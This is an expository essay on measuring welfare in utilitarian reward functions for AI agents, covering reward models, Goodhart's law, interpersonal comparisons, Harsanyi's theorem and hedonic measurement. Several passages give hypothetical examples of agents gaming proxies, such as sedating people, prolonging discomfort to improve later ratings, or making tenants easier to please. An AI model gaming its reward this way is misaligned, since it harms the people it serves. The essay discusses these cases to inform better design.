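# Measuring welfare in utilitarian reward functions for AI agents

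## What a utilitarian reward function is and what has to be decided to write one

A utilitarian reward function scores an AI agent's behaviour by the total welfare of everyone the behaviour affects. It combines the numerical scores that engineers use to train agents with utilitarianism, the moral view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. No instrument measures welfare directly, so whoever writes the function has to substitute something measurable, such as a facial expression, a questionnaire answer, a price or a count of lives saved. Researchers call this choice operationalisation and the measured quantity a proxy.

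### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a score. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces every such problem to three signals between the agent and its environment: states, actions and rewards. For an agent that runs the heating in a block of forty flats, the state is the information it has at a given moment, such as the temperature in each flat, the hour and the weather forecast. The action is a valve setting. The reward is a number the agent receives after the action, and the reward function is the rule that produces it, which might be the fuel cost with a minus sign. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

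"Total" needs some care. Heating has no last day, and an endless sum of positive rewards can be infinite for good and bad policies alike. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. The agent maximises the expected value of G. Engineers often discount for convenience, but the choice of γ becomes a moral one when the rewards stand for welfare. At 0.99 per step, a person's welfare a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same welfare now, and utilitarianism itself doesn't require that discount.

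### Is reinforcement learning already utilitarian?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes the best-known version of utilitarianism, act utilitarianism, as the view that the right action creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number of sentient creatures. As a reward it looks like this:

R(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s)

Here s is the state, wᵢ(s) is the welfare of individual i in that state, and Σ means "add up over every i". For the heating agent, if only tenants count and each flat has one tenant, R is the sum of forty numbers.

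A reinforcement learner already maximises a total, so the formula may seem unnecessary. Roff (2020) argues roughly this in *Expected Utilitarianism*, calling such a learner "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian". Both the learner and the utilitarian judge a present act by the good it will bring later. Both need a non-moral signal of what is good, which is reward for the learner and pleasure or pain for the utilitarian, and both are told to maximise it. Roff also finds the same failures in both. An agent that collects reward in a way its designer never intended resembles a person who plugs into Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that replaces real life with blissful experiences.

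The parallel does not extend to the sum, because G adds one stream of numbers over time, while Σ adds over persons. An agent can do the first without the second. Suppose the agent can treat two tenants, Ann and Ben, in three ways for two steps, with no discounting. Each cell gives the total reward under one of three reward functions.

| Welfare per step | Reward is Ann's welfare | Reward is Ann's plus Ben's | Reward is the lower of the two |
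|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: Ann 10, Ben 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Plan B: Ann 8, Ben 3 | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| Plan C: Ann 5, Ben 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The same learning algorithm would settle on plan A if rewarded for Ann's welfare alone, plan B if rewarded for the sum of both people's welfare, and plan C if rewarded for the lower of the two. Only the sum is a utilitarian reward. Roff nearly concedes the point by remarking that a reinforcement learner "is not a priori social". *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) also provides practical evidence by applying reinforcement learning to moral dilemmas with reward functions for rival moral theories, including deontological ones, which judge acts by rules rather than results.

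Gabriel makes the milder and more defensible claim that reinforcement learning will probably fit theories that maximise something over time more easily than theories that require only enough of it, or theories of rights, which forbid certain acts whatever the total. A designer can write a right into the reward as a heavy penalty for violating it, but a large enough gain elsewhere will then outweigh the penalty. The method therefore suits theories that judge acts by their consequences, but R will count everybody only if the designer writes it that way.

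### Standing, measurement, aggregation

To write R, a designer must decide which individuals i ranges over, what w is, how to measure it, and what justifies adding the measurements. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) gives a convenient order for these decisions, which it calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum discusses an AI system that follows the combined ethical views of society, so the designer collects each person's opinions about right and wrong rather than their level of welfare. The same scheme works for welfare. Baum's conclusion notes that asking whether to include the views of future generations is much like asking whether utilitarianism should count their welfare.

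Standing determines which individuals, indexed by i, have their welfare counted in the sum. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to travel from its occupants. They like speed, but the resulting pollution also affects people whose preferences the car doesn't consider. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming, a large difference when applied to all the world's cars. Standing is even harder to decide for software. If AI systems can feel pleasure and pain, and so have standing, anyone could add a million terms to the sum by making a million copies of one.

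Measurement involves deciding both what w is and how to observe it. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car could infer her preferences from her driving, which would suggest that she wants speed, or from a questionnaire, which would suggest that she wants to save energy. Both methods are technically easy, and a case can be made for each as the correct one. Measuring γ raises the same problem. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh future gains and losses against present ones. The discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity, and much of that spread seems to come from differences in the studies' procedures. A designer who hoped to set γ by asking the public could therefore get nearly any answer, depending on the procedure.

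Aggregation is the sum, Σ. Adding Ann's welfare number to Ben's requires interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one individual's number can meaningfully be compared with another's. This assumption has stronger and weaker forms.

Baum thinks the designer cannot leave all these decisions to the machine, because they determine how the machine would work out the answer. Similarly, before people can vote on who gets to vote, somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), a different Baum, argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views cannot replace the moral choices and only moves them, often to where nobody can see them.

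### What w could be

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonism is the view that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. The preference-satisfaction view is that welfare consists of getting what one wants, or would want if informed. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, typically knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

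Hedonism, preference theories and objective-list theories agree about most ordinary lives but can differ about unusual ones. Ruth, for example, believes that her husband loves her and that her friends are loyal. Both beliefs are false, but she never finds out and dies content. A hedonist would say that her life went exactly as well as if they had been true. A preference theorist would say that she lost something, because she wanted to be loved and not just to believe she was. An objective-list theorist would agree that she lost something. If Ruth had never cared whether the affection was genuine so long as it was pleasant, the preference theorist would no longer think she had lost anything, but the objective-list theorist still would.

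This difference affects what an agent does. If w is pleasure and the truth would only hurt Ruth, the highest-scoring policy is to help maintain the pretense.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) gives other cases where what people want differs from what feels good, such as a monk who fasts for two weeks for a higher calling. It also lists problems with using preferences as the standard. People want things they turn out not to like, and they want things because they have the facts wrong. The common fix is to count what a person would want with more knowledge and reflection, but the essay acknowledges that different ways of idealising a preference may give significantly different results. Its author guesses that the two standards agree about 90% of the time for their own selfish preferences. That is reassuring for daily life but less so for an optimiser,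 which may find its highest scores in the cases where the standards disagree.

### A theory of welfare is not yet a measure of it

A theory of welfare is an account of what makes a life go well, while a measure is a number that somebody can collect. People easily confuse the two. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay notes that economists tend to work with preferences because they can observe choices. That is a good reason to use preferences as a measure, but not a reason to think that welfare consists of getting what one wants.

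Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, give two examples of the gap between a metric and what it is meant to measure. Google treated more hours spent watching YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. According to a former engineer there, this favored conspiracy videos, because viewers who think the rest of the media is lying stay on YouTube. In the second example, researchers looked for the factors in patients' records that best predicted a stroke, and found accidental injuries and colonoscopies among them. The records showed strokes only through the billing codes of people who had seen a doctor and got a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

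A better instrument doesn't settle the matter either. If asked how satisfied she is with her life, Ruth will sincerely say nine out of ten. That score may measure her feelings perfectly, but it is a very inaccurate measure of whether she got what she wanted. No improvement to the questionnaire will fix that, because she doesn't know whether she got it.

### Learning the score from comparisons

Designers often train a reward model instead of writing the reward down. A reward model learns from human judgments, and its output serves as the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic steps for language models: train a model that can follow questions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. Designers usually build the reward model by replacing the last layer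 of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, according to a statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

The judgments are mostly comparisons, since people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade each. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns scores into predictions about such comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

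If two options have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person chooses either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The formula uses only the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding 1,000 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore fix the scores only up to an added constant, and *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that even this requires a chain of comparisons linking the items. If raters compare hospital stays only with hospital stays and holidays only with holidays, each group has its own arbitrary constant, and an item scored 3 in one group may be worse than an item scored 2 in the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that one should test a reward model on how well it predicts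 new comparisons and how it behaves in use, and not read its raw score as an absolute utility.

The missing constant doesn't matter to a utilitarian when the group of people is fixed, because it adds the same amount to the total of every outcome. It does matter when the agent's actions affect how many people there are, because each extra person adds the arbitrary constant to the total.

Developers usually pool the comparisons of many raters and fit one score to all of them, which raises a separate problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the result isn't a neutral "human preference". It depends on who was sampled and on the formula used for fitting, and it can act as a hidden rule for weighing some people against others. Developers therefore aggregate people's preferences without deliberately choosing how to do it.

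### What optimising does to a proxy

Every quantity mentioned so far is a proxy, and a proxy that tracks welfare well when people only observe it may stop doing so once an agent optimizes it. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in 1975. Central banks had chosen monetary measures that had a stable relation to inflation, but the relation usually broke down after the banks made those measures targets. The popular wording, which Thomas and Uminsky trace to Marilyn Strathern in 1997, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

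Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens. The welfare examples here are new.

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for error in the proxy. Of a thousand care homes, the one with the top satisfaction score probably owes part of its lead to a lucky survey.
- Extremal: the proxy reaches values where the old relation no longer holds. Smiles go with enjoyment on ordinary days, but a face that smiles for sixteen hours without a break is more likely a sign of drugs or fear.
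- Causal: acting on the proxy doesn't act on the goal. Contented people sleep well, so an agent sedates everybody.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the proxy. A landlord learns that the agent sends repair money to unhappy buildings and coaches the tenants to complain.

Reward models are vulnerable to the causal form of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

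The four effects aren't equally dangerous. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable because no proxy is exact, but in their simple model high-scoring options are still better than average, only less good than they look. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm, but if extreme errors are common enough, a higher score among the top options goes with less of what the designer wanted. The extremal and causal effects should worry a designer of welfare rewards more. An agent that only picked from a list of existing situations would mostly run into the regressional effect, but a capable agent creates new situations, including ones nobody had seen when the proxy was checked against welfare.

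## What adding up different people's welfare assumes

A designer with a perfect gauge of each tenant's welfare still couldn't simply add up the readings. Each gauge shows whether its own tenant is doing better or worse, but a point on Ann's may be worth more or less than a point on Ben's. Suppose that Ann, Ben and a third tenant, Cal, score three new heating plans like this:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
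|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Cal | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum | 19 | 18 | 11 |

Plan A has the highest total. But if each of Ben's points represents as much welfare as two of anyone else's, his scores on a common scale are 10, 14 and 10, and plan B wins by 25 to 24. We can't tell from Ben's scores alone whether his points represent more welfare than other people's.

### Levels of comparability

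Economists classify welfare numbers by how they can be rescaled without losing information. For example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every reading by 1.8 and adds 32, but loses no information about the temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines each level of comparability by the rescalings it permits. In the table, wᵢ is person i's welfare number and every a is positive.

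| Level | Permitted rescaling | Example of a statement that survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison between people | Any increasing function, different for each person | Ann is better off under A than under B |
| Cardinal, no comparison between people | aᵢwᵢ + bᵢ | Ann gains as much from C to B as from B to A |
| Cardinal, comparable units | awᵢ + bᵢ | Ann gains twice as much from B to A as Ben does from A to B |
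| Cardinal, fully comparable | awᵢ + b | Under A, Ann is better off than Ben |

A sum over a fixed group of people needs comparable units. If each person's score wᵢ becomes awᵢ + bᵢ, with a > 0, the total Σwᵢ becomes aΣwᵢ + Σbᵢ. Both a and Σbᵢ are the same for every plan, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. For instance, adding 100 to all of Ben's scores gives totals of 119, 118 and 111, and plan A still wins by one point. If each person has a separate multiplier aᵢ, the ranking can flip, as it did when Ben's points counted double.

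The sum doesn't need comparable levels. The economist John Harsanyi (2008) says in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that a utilitarian need not care whether different people's scales start from comparable zeros. A rule that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person does need comparable levels. In the raw scores, the worst-off person has 5 under both A and B. Subtracting 3 from all of Ben's scores lowers that minimum to 2 under A and 4 under B, so the rule now favors B, although the sum still favors A. As with the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores, the sum's ranking is unaffected by the choice of zeros only while the group stays the same.

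Refusing to compare welfare between people limits how it can be combined. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options and only ordinal, non-comparable information, no rule can simultaneously rank the options consistently whatever people's preferences are, respect unanimous preferences, judge each pair of options by people's preferences over that pair alone, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen later showed that the problem remains with cardinal scales if they can't be compared between people. Among the rules that *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) considers, only dictatorships work with ordinal, non-comparable information. If units of welfare are comparable between people, the utilitarian sum meets all of Arrow's conditions.

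### Robbins's denial

Economists once made such comparisons freely. They reasoned that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more dollars that person has, so it matters less to the rich than to the poor, and a tax that moves money from rich to poor raises total welfare. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* calls this the favorite demonstration of the "old welfare economics". Lionel Robbins, the British economist who wrote the *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), objected to extending the reasoning from one person to two. We can know that Ann's thousandth dollar matters less to her than her tenth without knowing how either compares with Ben's tenth. Robbins concluded that the comparison between people is an ethical judgment, not a scientific finding.

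Economists who accepted this fell back on the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. The principle rules out plan C, since A is better for Ann and no worse for Ben or Cal, but it does not rank A against B. Most of a heating agent's decisions are like the choice between A and B, because on a cold night the boiler can warm one flat only by leaving less heat for another. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, adds that an economist who refuses all comparisons could not even object to a change that made a few rich people slightly richer and almost everybody else much poorer.

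Ng argues that different people's welfare can be compared, and begins with a large difference. Most people would agree that one person's wish to stay out of a pool of boiling water is at least a hundred times stronger than another person's wish to avoid an ant bite. Small differences are much harder to judge, but that doesn't make the comparison impossible.

Harsanyi tried to explain what a comparison of different people's welfare is about. People in the same circumstances differ in how well off they are because of their genes, education and experience. If one set of psychological laws connects circumstances and personal characteristics to welfare, then there is a true answer to how well off Ann would be in Ben's position. We know those laws badly and will often be wrong, particularly about people from very different backgrounds, but our comparisons are still meaningful when they are mistaken.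 Harsanyi accepted that some cases may be hopeless, such as working out whether the admirers of some esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

This answers the charge of meaninglessness well, but it assumes that the psychological laws would put everyone's welfare on a single scale, which is part of what Robbins denied.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, took another route and derived the sum from premises that don't mention adding. They concern lotteries, meaning options whose outcome is uncertain. Lotteries also supply a scale, known as von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. If a coin toss between plans A and C is exactly as good for Ann as plan B, then B lies halfway between them on her scale. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*,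 sets out three premises:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each individual obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. The ranking is complete and consistent, no outcome is infinitely better than another, and mixing the same third possibility into two lotteries doesn't change which is better.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

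From these it follows that overall value is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Transferred to the flats, it compares two coin tosses. With the first coin, heads warms both Ann's flat and Ben's, and tails leaves both cold. With the second, heads warms only Ann's and tails warms only Ben's. If each tenant cares only about their own flat, both coins give each of them a 50% chance of warmth, so by premise 3 the coins are equally good overall. Let V be overall value, with V = 0 when both flats are cold. Premise 2 then allows us to write the value of each coin as an average:

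½V(both warm) + ½ × 0 = ½V(only Ann warm) + ½V(only Ben warm)

Doubling both sides gives V(both warm) = V(only Ann warm) + V(only Ben warm), which is the addition Harsanyi sought. When an action affects only Ann, premise 3 makes the overall ranking follow hers, so V is her utility times some fixed weight. The same is true for Ben.

The two coins also illustrate an objection to premise 3. The first coin always leaves the tenants equal, while the second always leaves one warm and one cold. Somebody who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the first coin and deny premise 3. Others, including the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, have denied premise 2. Suppose there is one working radiator, and giving it to Ann would be as good as giving it to Ben. Premise 2 implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than just giving it to Ann, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

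*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the Pareto principle holds only approximately, the overall ranking is still close to a weighted sum.

### What the theorem leaves open

Sen replied that Harsanyi had derived "only linearity", not utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes how good gambles are and may not be proportional to welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of welfare. Two people with 5 units of welfare each have the same total as one with 10 and one with 0, but adding square roots gives about 4.5 for the equal pair and 3.2 for the unequal one. A planner who added these utilities would satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises and still give extra weight to the worse off, which a utilitarian doesn't do. John Weymark added that even the linearity depends on how the rankings are represented as numbers.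 Replacing each utility with some other increasing function of it would leave the underlying rankings unchanged, but the overall formula would no longer be a sum.

Harsanyi has defenders on this point. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start with an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the sum of people's welfare. They assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises, and prove that anyone else who satisfies the premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", arguing that "well-being" did not refer to an exact quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it exact using gambles.

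The weights are a bigger problem for somebody writing a reward function. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum, and Fleurbaey and Mongin's result has the same limit. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) says a later version of the theorem couldn't guarantee equal weights without giving utility scales a cardinal meaning. With weights a, b and c for Ann, Ben and Cal, plan A beats plan B exactly when 4a > 2b + c. Plan A therefore wins if the weights are equal, but plan B wins if Ben's weight is doubled, and Harsanyi's premises permit both sets of weights.

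Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal treatment by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. But applying this principle assumes that we can already tell when Ann and Ben are at the same level. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person has to act as if making such comparisons, even where the evidence doesn't settle them. A reward function's designer is in much the same position, because any sum of people's welfare contains an exchange rate between them, whether or not anyone has evidence for it.

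### The smallest noticeable difference as a unit

In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed a natural unit of welfare, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Edgeworth assumed that this increment is equal for everybody and thought the assumption incapable of proof. Ng derives it from an axiom about majorities. If at least half the population prefers x to y, and nobody prefers y to x, then x is socially better. (For an odd number of people the axiom needs a small adjustment.)

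If social welfare changes smoothly, it follows that raising the welfare of half the population by a step just too small for them to notice, and lowering the welfare of the other half by such a step, leaves social welfare unchanged. For example, the first and second of four tenants might each gain one step while the third and fourth each lose one. The first and third might then each gain a step while the second and fourth each lose one. Neither change affects social welfare. The second and third tenants are back where they started, the first has gained two steps and the fourth has lost two. A two-step gain for one person therefore exactly offsets a two-step loss for another, whoever they are, so social welfare is the unweighted sum of individual welfare.

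The argument's axiom already assumes a comparison between different people's welfare. It ranks a gain that half the population can notice above a loss that the other half can't, regardless of how much either matters. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also point out that on this measure a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same improvement. If Ann can distinguish 40 levels of discomfort between a freezing flat and a comfortable one, and Ben only 10, warming Ann's flat counts four times as much as warming Ben's. That is right if Ann suffers more from cold, but wrong if she only notices finer differences in it, like a wine taster who can distinguish twenty bottles but enjoys them all about equally.

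Counting the steps is also awkward. In Ng's example, someone who can't taste the difference between 2 spoons of sugar and 1.95, or between 1.95 and 1.9, may still prefer 2 to 1.9. An experimenter who tested only neighboring amounts would find no difference.

### Rough comparisons

*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) builds a theory on the comparisons people are sure of. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are dying of hemorrhagic fever, Zara is better off. If both families live in similar comfort, it may be impossible to say who is happier. Pivato therefore uses a partial ranking of combinations of psychology and circumstances, which leaves many pairs unranked. This could be because we don't know the complete ranking, or because there is no fact about how those pairs compare.

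In the utilitarian version of the theory, one outcome is better than another if it is better on every welfare scale that fits the agreed comparisons. Suppose we know only that a point of Ben's or Cal's is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 of Ann's. Plan A is then better than plan B across that whole range, since 2b + c is at most 3.6. If the range is 0.5 to 1.5, A is better at one end and B at the other, so neither ranks above the other. Plan C loses in every case. Pivato thinks that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as moving wealth from the very rich to the destitute or quarantining a few people to protect millions.

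A partial ranking seems the most honest treatment of the evidence, but it doesn't provide a number for every outcome, as a reward function must. A designer could instead use it as a check, letting the agent act when all plausible exchange rates between people's welfare agree on the choice and refer the choice to a person when they don't.

### Normalisation

A designer who needs a complete ranking can rescale everyone's scores by a common rule. Harsanyi notes that matching people's welfare levels at two points is enough to make cardinal scales comparable, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a thermometer's scale. Range normalisation treats everyone's worst options as equal and everyone's best options as equal, setting them to 0 and 1. Variance normalisation subtracts each person's average from their scores and divides the results by their standard deviation. Unit-sum normalisation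 divides each score by the total of that person's scores, so that everyone's scores add up to 1.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice | What it treats as equal between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 19 | 18 | 11 | A | One point |
| Range | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | B | The distance from worst option to best |
| Variance | −0.19 | 2.83 | −2.64 | B | The typical spread of scores |
| Unit-sum | 1.21 | 1.12 | 0.67 | A | The total score over all options |

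Plan B wins under the range rule because Ben and Cal both like it best, and the rule rescales Cal's one-point preference to count as much as Ann's eight-point one. The unit-sum rule gives the same winner as the raw sum here, but that depends on where Ann's scale starts. If she had added 10 to all her scores, B would have won under the unit-sum rule by 1.12 to 1.03, while the winners under the other three rules would not have changed. Unit-sum normalisation therefore requires a meaningful zero, which few questionnaires have.

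Economists call the sum of range-normalised utilities relative utilitarianism, and several have derived it from axioms. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives it from Harsanyi's theorem plus conditions that fix the weights. The weights still depend on which options are included. Suppose somebody proposes plan D, which turns the boiler off, and Ann scores it 1 while Ben and Cal score it 0. Nobody wants plan D, but it widens Ben's and Cal's ranges, which shrinks their normalised preference for B over A. Plan A now wins by 2.55 to 2.50. A capable agent keeps finding new options, so the designer would have to fix in advance the set of options used to calculate the ranges, and that choice would partly decide the result.

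According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Hausman doubted that it is fair to count each person's best option as the same level of welfare. One person may be fully satisfied with cheap food and another only with caviar, and it isn't obvious that the two are equally well off when each gets what they like best.

Normalisation works worst when one person really does feel more than the others. Suppose a nerve disorder makes cold agonising for Ann, so her eight-point range is accurate, while Ben and Cal have only mild preferences. Plan B then gives Ann 4 points less real welfare than plan A, and gives Ben and Cal 3 points more between them. The range rule still chooses plan B, which is a mistake if the aim is the most welfare. Normalisation makes more sense as a voting rule, because it gives everybody the same say and Cal can't win by writing 600 instead of 6.

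Raw sums have the opposite weakness. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more welfare from any resource than anyone else. Suppose nine tenants and a monster share 100 units of heat. Each unit gives a tenant 1 point and the monster 10, however much heat it already has. The raw sum is highest, at 1,000, when the monster gets all the heat. Under range normalisation, each unit adds 0.01 whoever receives it, so the monster loses its advantage.

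A consistent utilitarian can accept that a real utility monster should get the heat. The practical worry is a false monster, because a sensor that overstates Cal's welfare tenfold affects the raw sum in the same way. Ordinary tenants probably differ less in how much they can feel than in how they use a ten-point scale, so normalising their scores is a safer mistake than adding raw scores, except in a building where one tenant is in severe pain.

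### Adding over people and over time

A reinforcement learner also adds rewards over many steps, and people's preferences can change along the way, partly because of what the agent does. Kulkarni and Neth, in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, model this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the state consists of everybody's current utility function, and the action is the option chosen for the group. Kulkarni and Neth impose four conditions on the reward:

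- If everybody gets more utility from x than from y, x earns more reward.
- The ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y.
- The ranking survives any rescaling of the form awᵢ + bᵢ, so only comparable units matter.
- Swapping people's utility functions among them changes nothing.

They prove that a reward function meets all four exactly when, in every state, it ranks the actions by the sum of people's utilities.

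This agreement with utilitarianism covers only the ranking of actions within a single step. The reward could be any increasing function of total welfare, and the choice of function matters once rewards are added across steps. Suppose one policy produces a total welfare of 10 today and 0 tomorrow, another produces 4 on both days, and there is no discounting. If the reward is the total itself, the first policy scores higher, by 10 to 8. If the reward is the square root of each day's total, the second scores higher, by 4 to about 3.2. Both rewards meet the four conditions, but only a reward that increases linearly with the total is also utilitarian over time.

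The conditions also never compare actions taken in different states. A designer could therefore add a bonus for reaching states in which the tenants are easy to please, and the reward would still satisfy the conditions. An agent trained on this reward would learn to make the tenants easier to please instead of adjusting the heating.

Kulkarni and Neth show that a good long-run policy will sometimes choose an option that everyone currently likes less than another. All the tenants in a building may prefer a warm flat today to a day without heating for boiler repairs, even if the repairs prevent a breakdown in January. David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia had earlier held that an organisation should never choose an option when all its members prefer another. Kulkarni and Neth reject that rule for long-run welfare, and they seem to be right, since it would forbid the boiler repairs.

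When preferences can change, the problem of comparing different people's welfare also arises within a single life. Pivato observes that choosing between treatments for a depressed patient means comparing slightly different people, since each treatment would leave the patient with a different psychology. An agent whose actions affect what Ann will want next year has to make the same kind of comparison. The constants bᵢ dropped out of the sum earlier because they were the same whatever the agent did. If the agent's choice determines which Ann there will be, each possible Ann has her own constant, so they no longer drop out and comparable units are not enough.

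## Pleasure and stress read from faces, bodies and brains

According to hedonism, welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain. People feel pleasure and pain at particular moments, and these feelings often show in the face, the pulse or the brain, so a designer who accepts hedonism has an obvious place to look for w. An agent could read these signals all day without asking anyone a question.

### Adding up moments

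The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked out what such readings should add up to. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, use the term "instant utility" for how pleasant or unpleasant a single moment is. They propose measuring it from reports that people make on the spot or from physiological signs, including subtle movements of the face. The total for an episode is the area under the curve:

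U = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, positive when the moment is pleasant and negative when it is unpleasant. Every moment carries the same weight, so a reinforcement learner that followed the theory would set its discount factor γ to 1. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) defines a person's objective happiness over a period as the average of u(t), not the total. Both measures rank periods of equal length in the same order, but adding an hour of mild pleasure to a wonderful day raises the total and lowers the average.

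Kahneman and colleagues argue for measuring every moment, despite the effort, because neither choices nor memories are a reliable guide to what people felt. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Because he never remembers the shock, he has no preference between the toasters, and his choices don't reveal the pain.

People without amnesia also misremember how they felt. Patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the whole procedure. The later ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst moment and the last one, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes. Suppose one patient's pain runs 4, 7, 8 and another's runs 4, 7, 8, 5, 2. The second patient suffers more in total, 26 against 19,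 but will remember a milder procedure because the average of peak and end is 5, against 8 for the first. Researchers tested this on 682 patients by leaving the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of them, and those patients rated the procedure as less bad. An agent rewarded for ratings given afterwards could likewise learn to prolong people's discomfort with a milder ending.

Kahneman and colleagues also thought instant utility could be compared between people, because feelings have a natural zero, "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". But adding up utility across a fixed group of people requires comparable units, not a shared zero. The colonoscopy research provides some evidence about units. An observer in the room estimated the pain of 53 patients every minute, and the peak-and-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later reports. So people seem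 to use similar scales for pain, although stoic patients who groan less and report lower numbers, but feel just as much pain, would produce the same correlation.

### Objections to counting only moments

In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) rejects the idea that welfare is a sum of momentary pleasures and advises economists to keep using preference satisfaction as their measure. Kahneman and colleagues had already said that their method applies only where a separate value judgment makes felt experience the relevant standard.

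In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) suggests two conditions for making that judgment. The first is that the measurement captures everything the person feels at the time. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. The second is that the episode could be added to a life without changing the rest of it. A party fails this condition because the guest looks forward to it for a week and remembers it for years. Read could not think of any episode that meets it.

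The first condition is more serious for an agent than for a psychologist, because a sensor usually picks up a narrower range of experience than a questionnaire does. The second is less of a problem for an agent that keeps measuring for years, because memories of the party will show up in later readings.

Read also describes Vincent van Gogh who, at least in legend, struggled all his life for no reward and might still have preferred that life to a happy, unremarkable one. Better sensors wouldn't answer this objection, because it is to hedonism itself. Kahneman eventually moved in the same direction, and said in a 2018 interview that people's satisfaction with the story they tell about their lives matters more.

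### The dispute over happy faces

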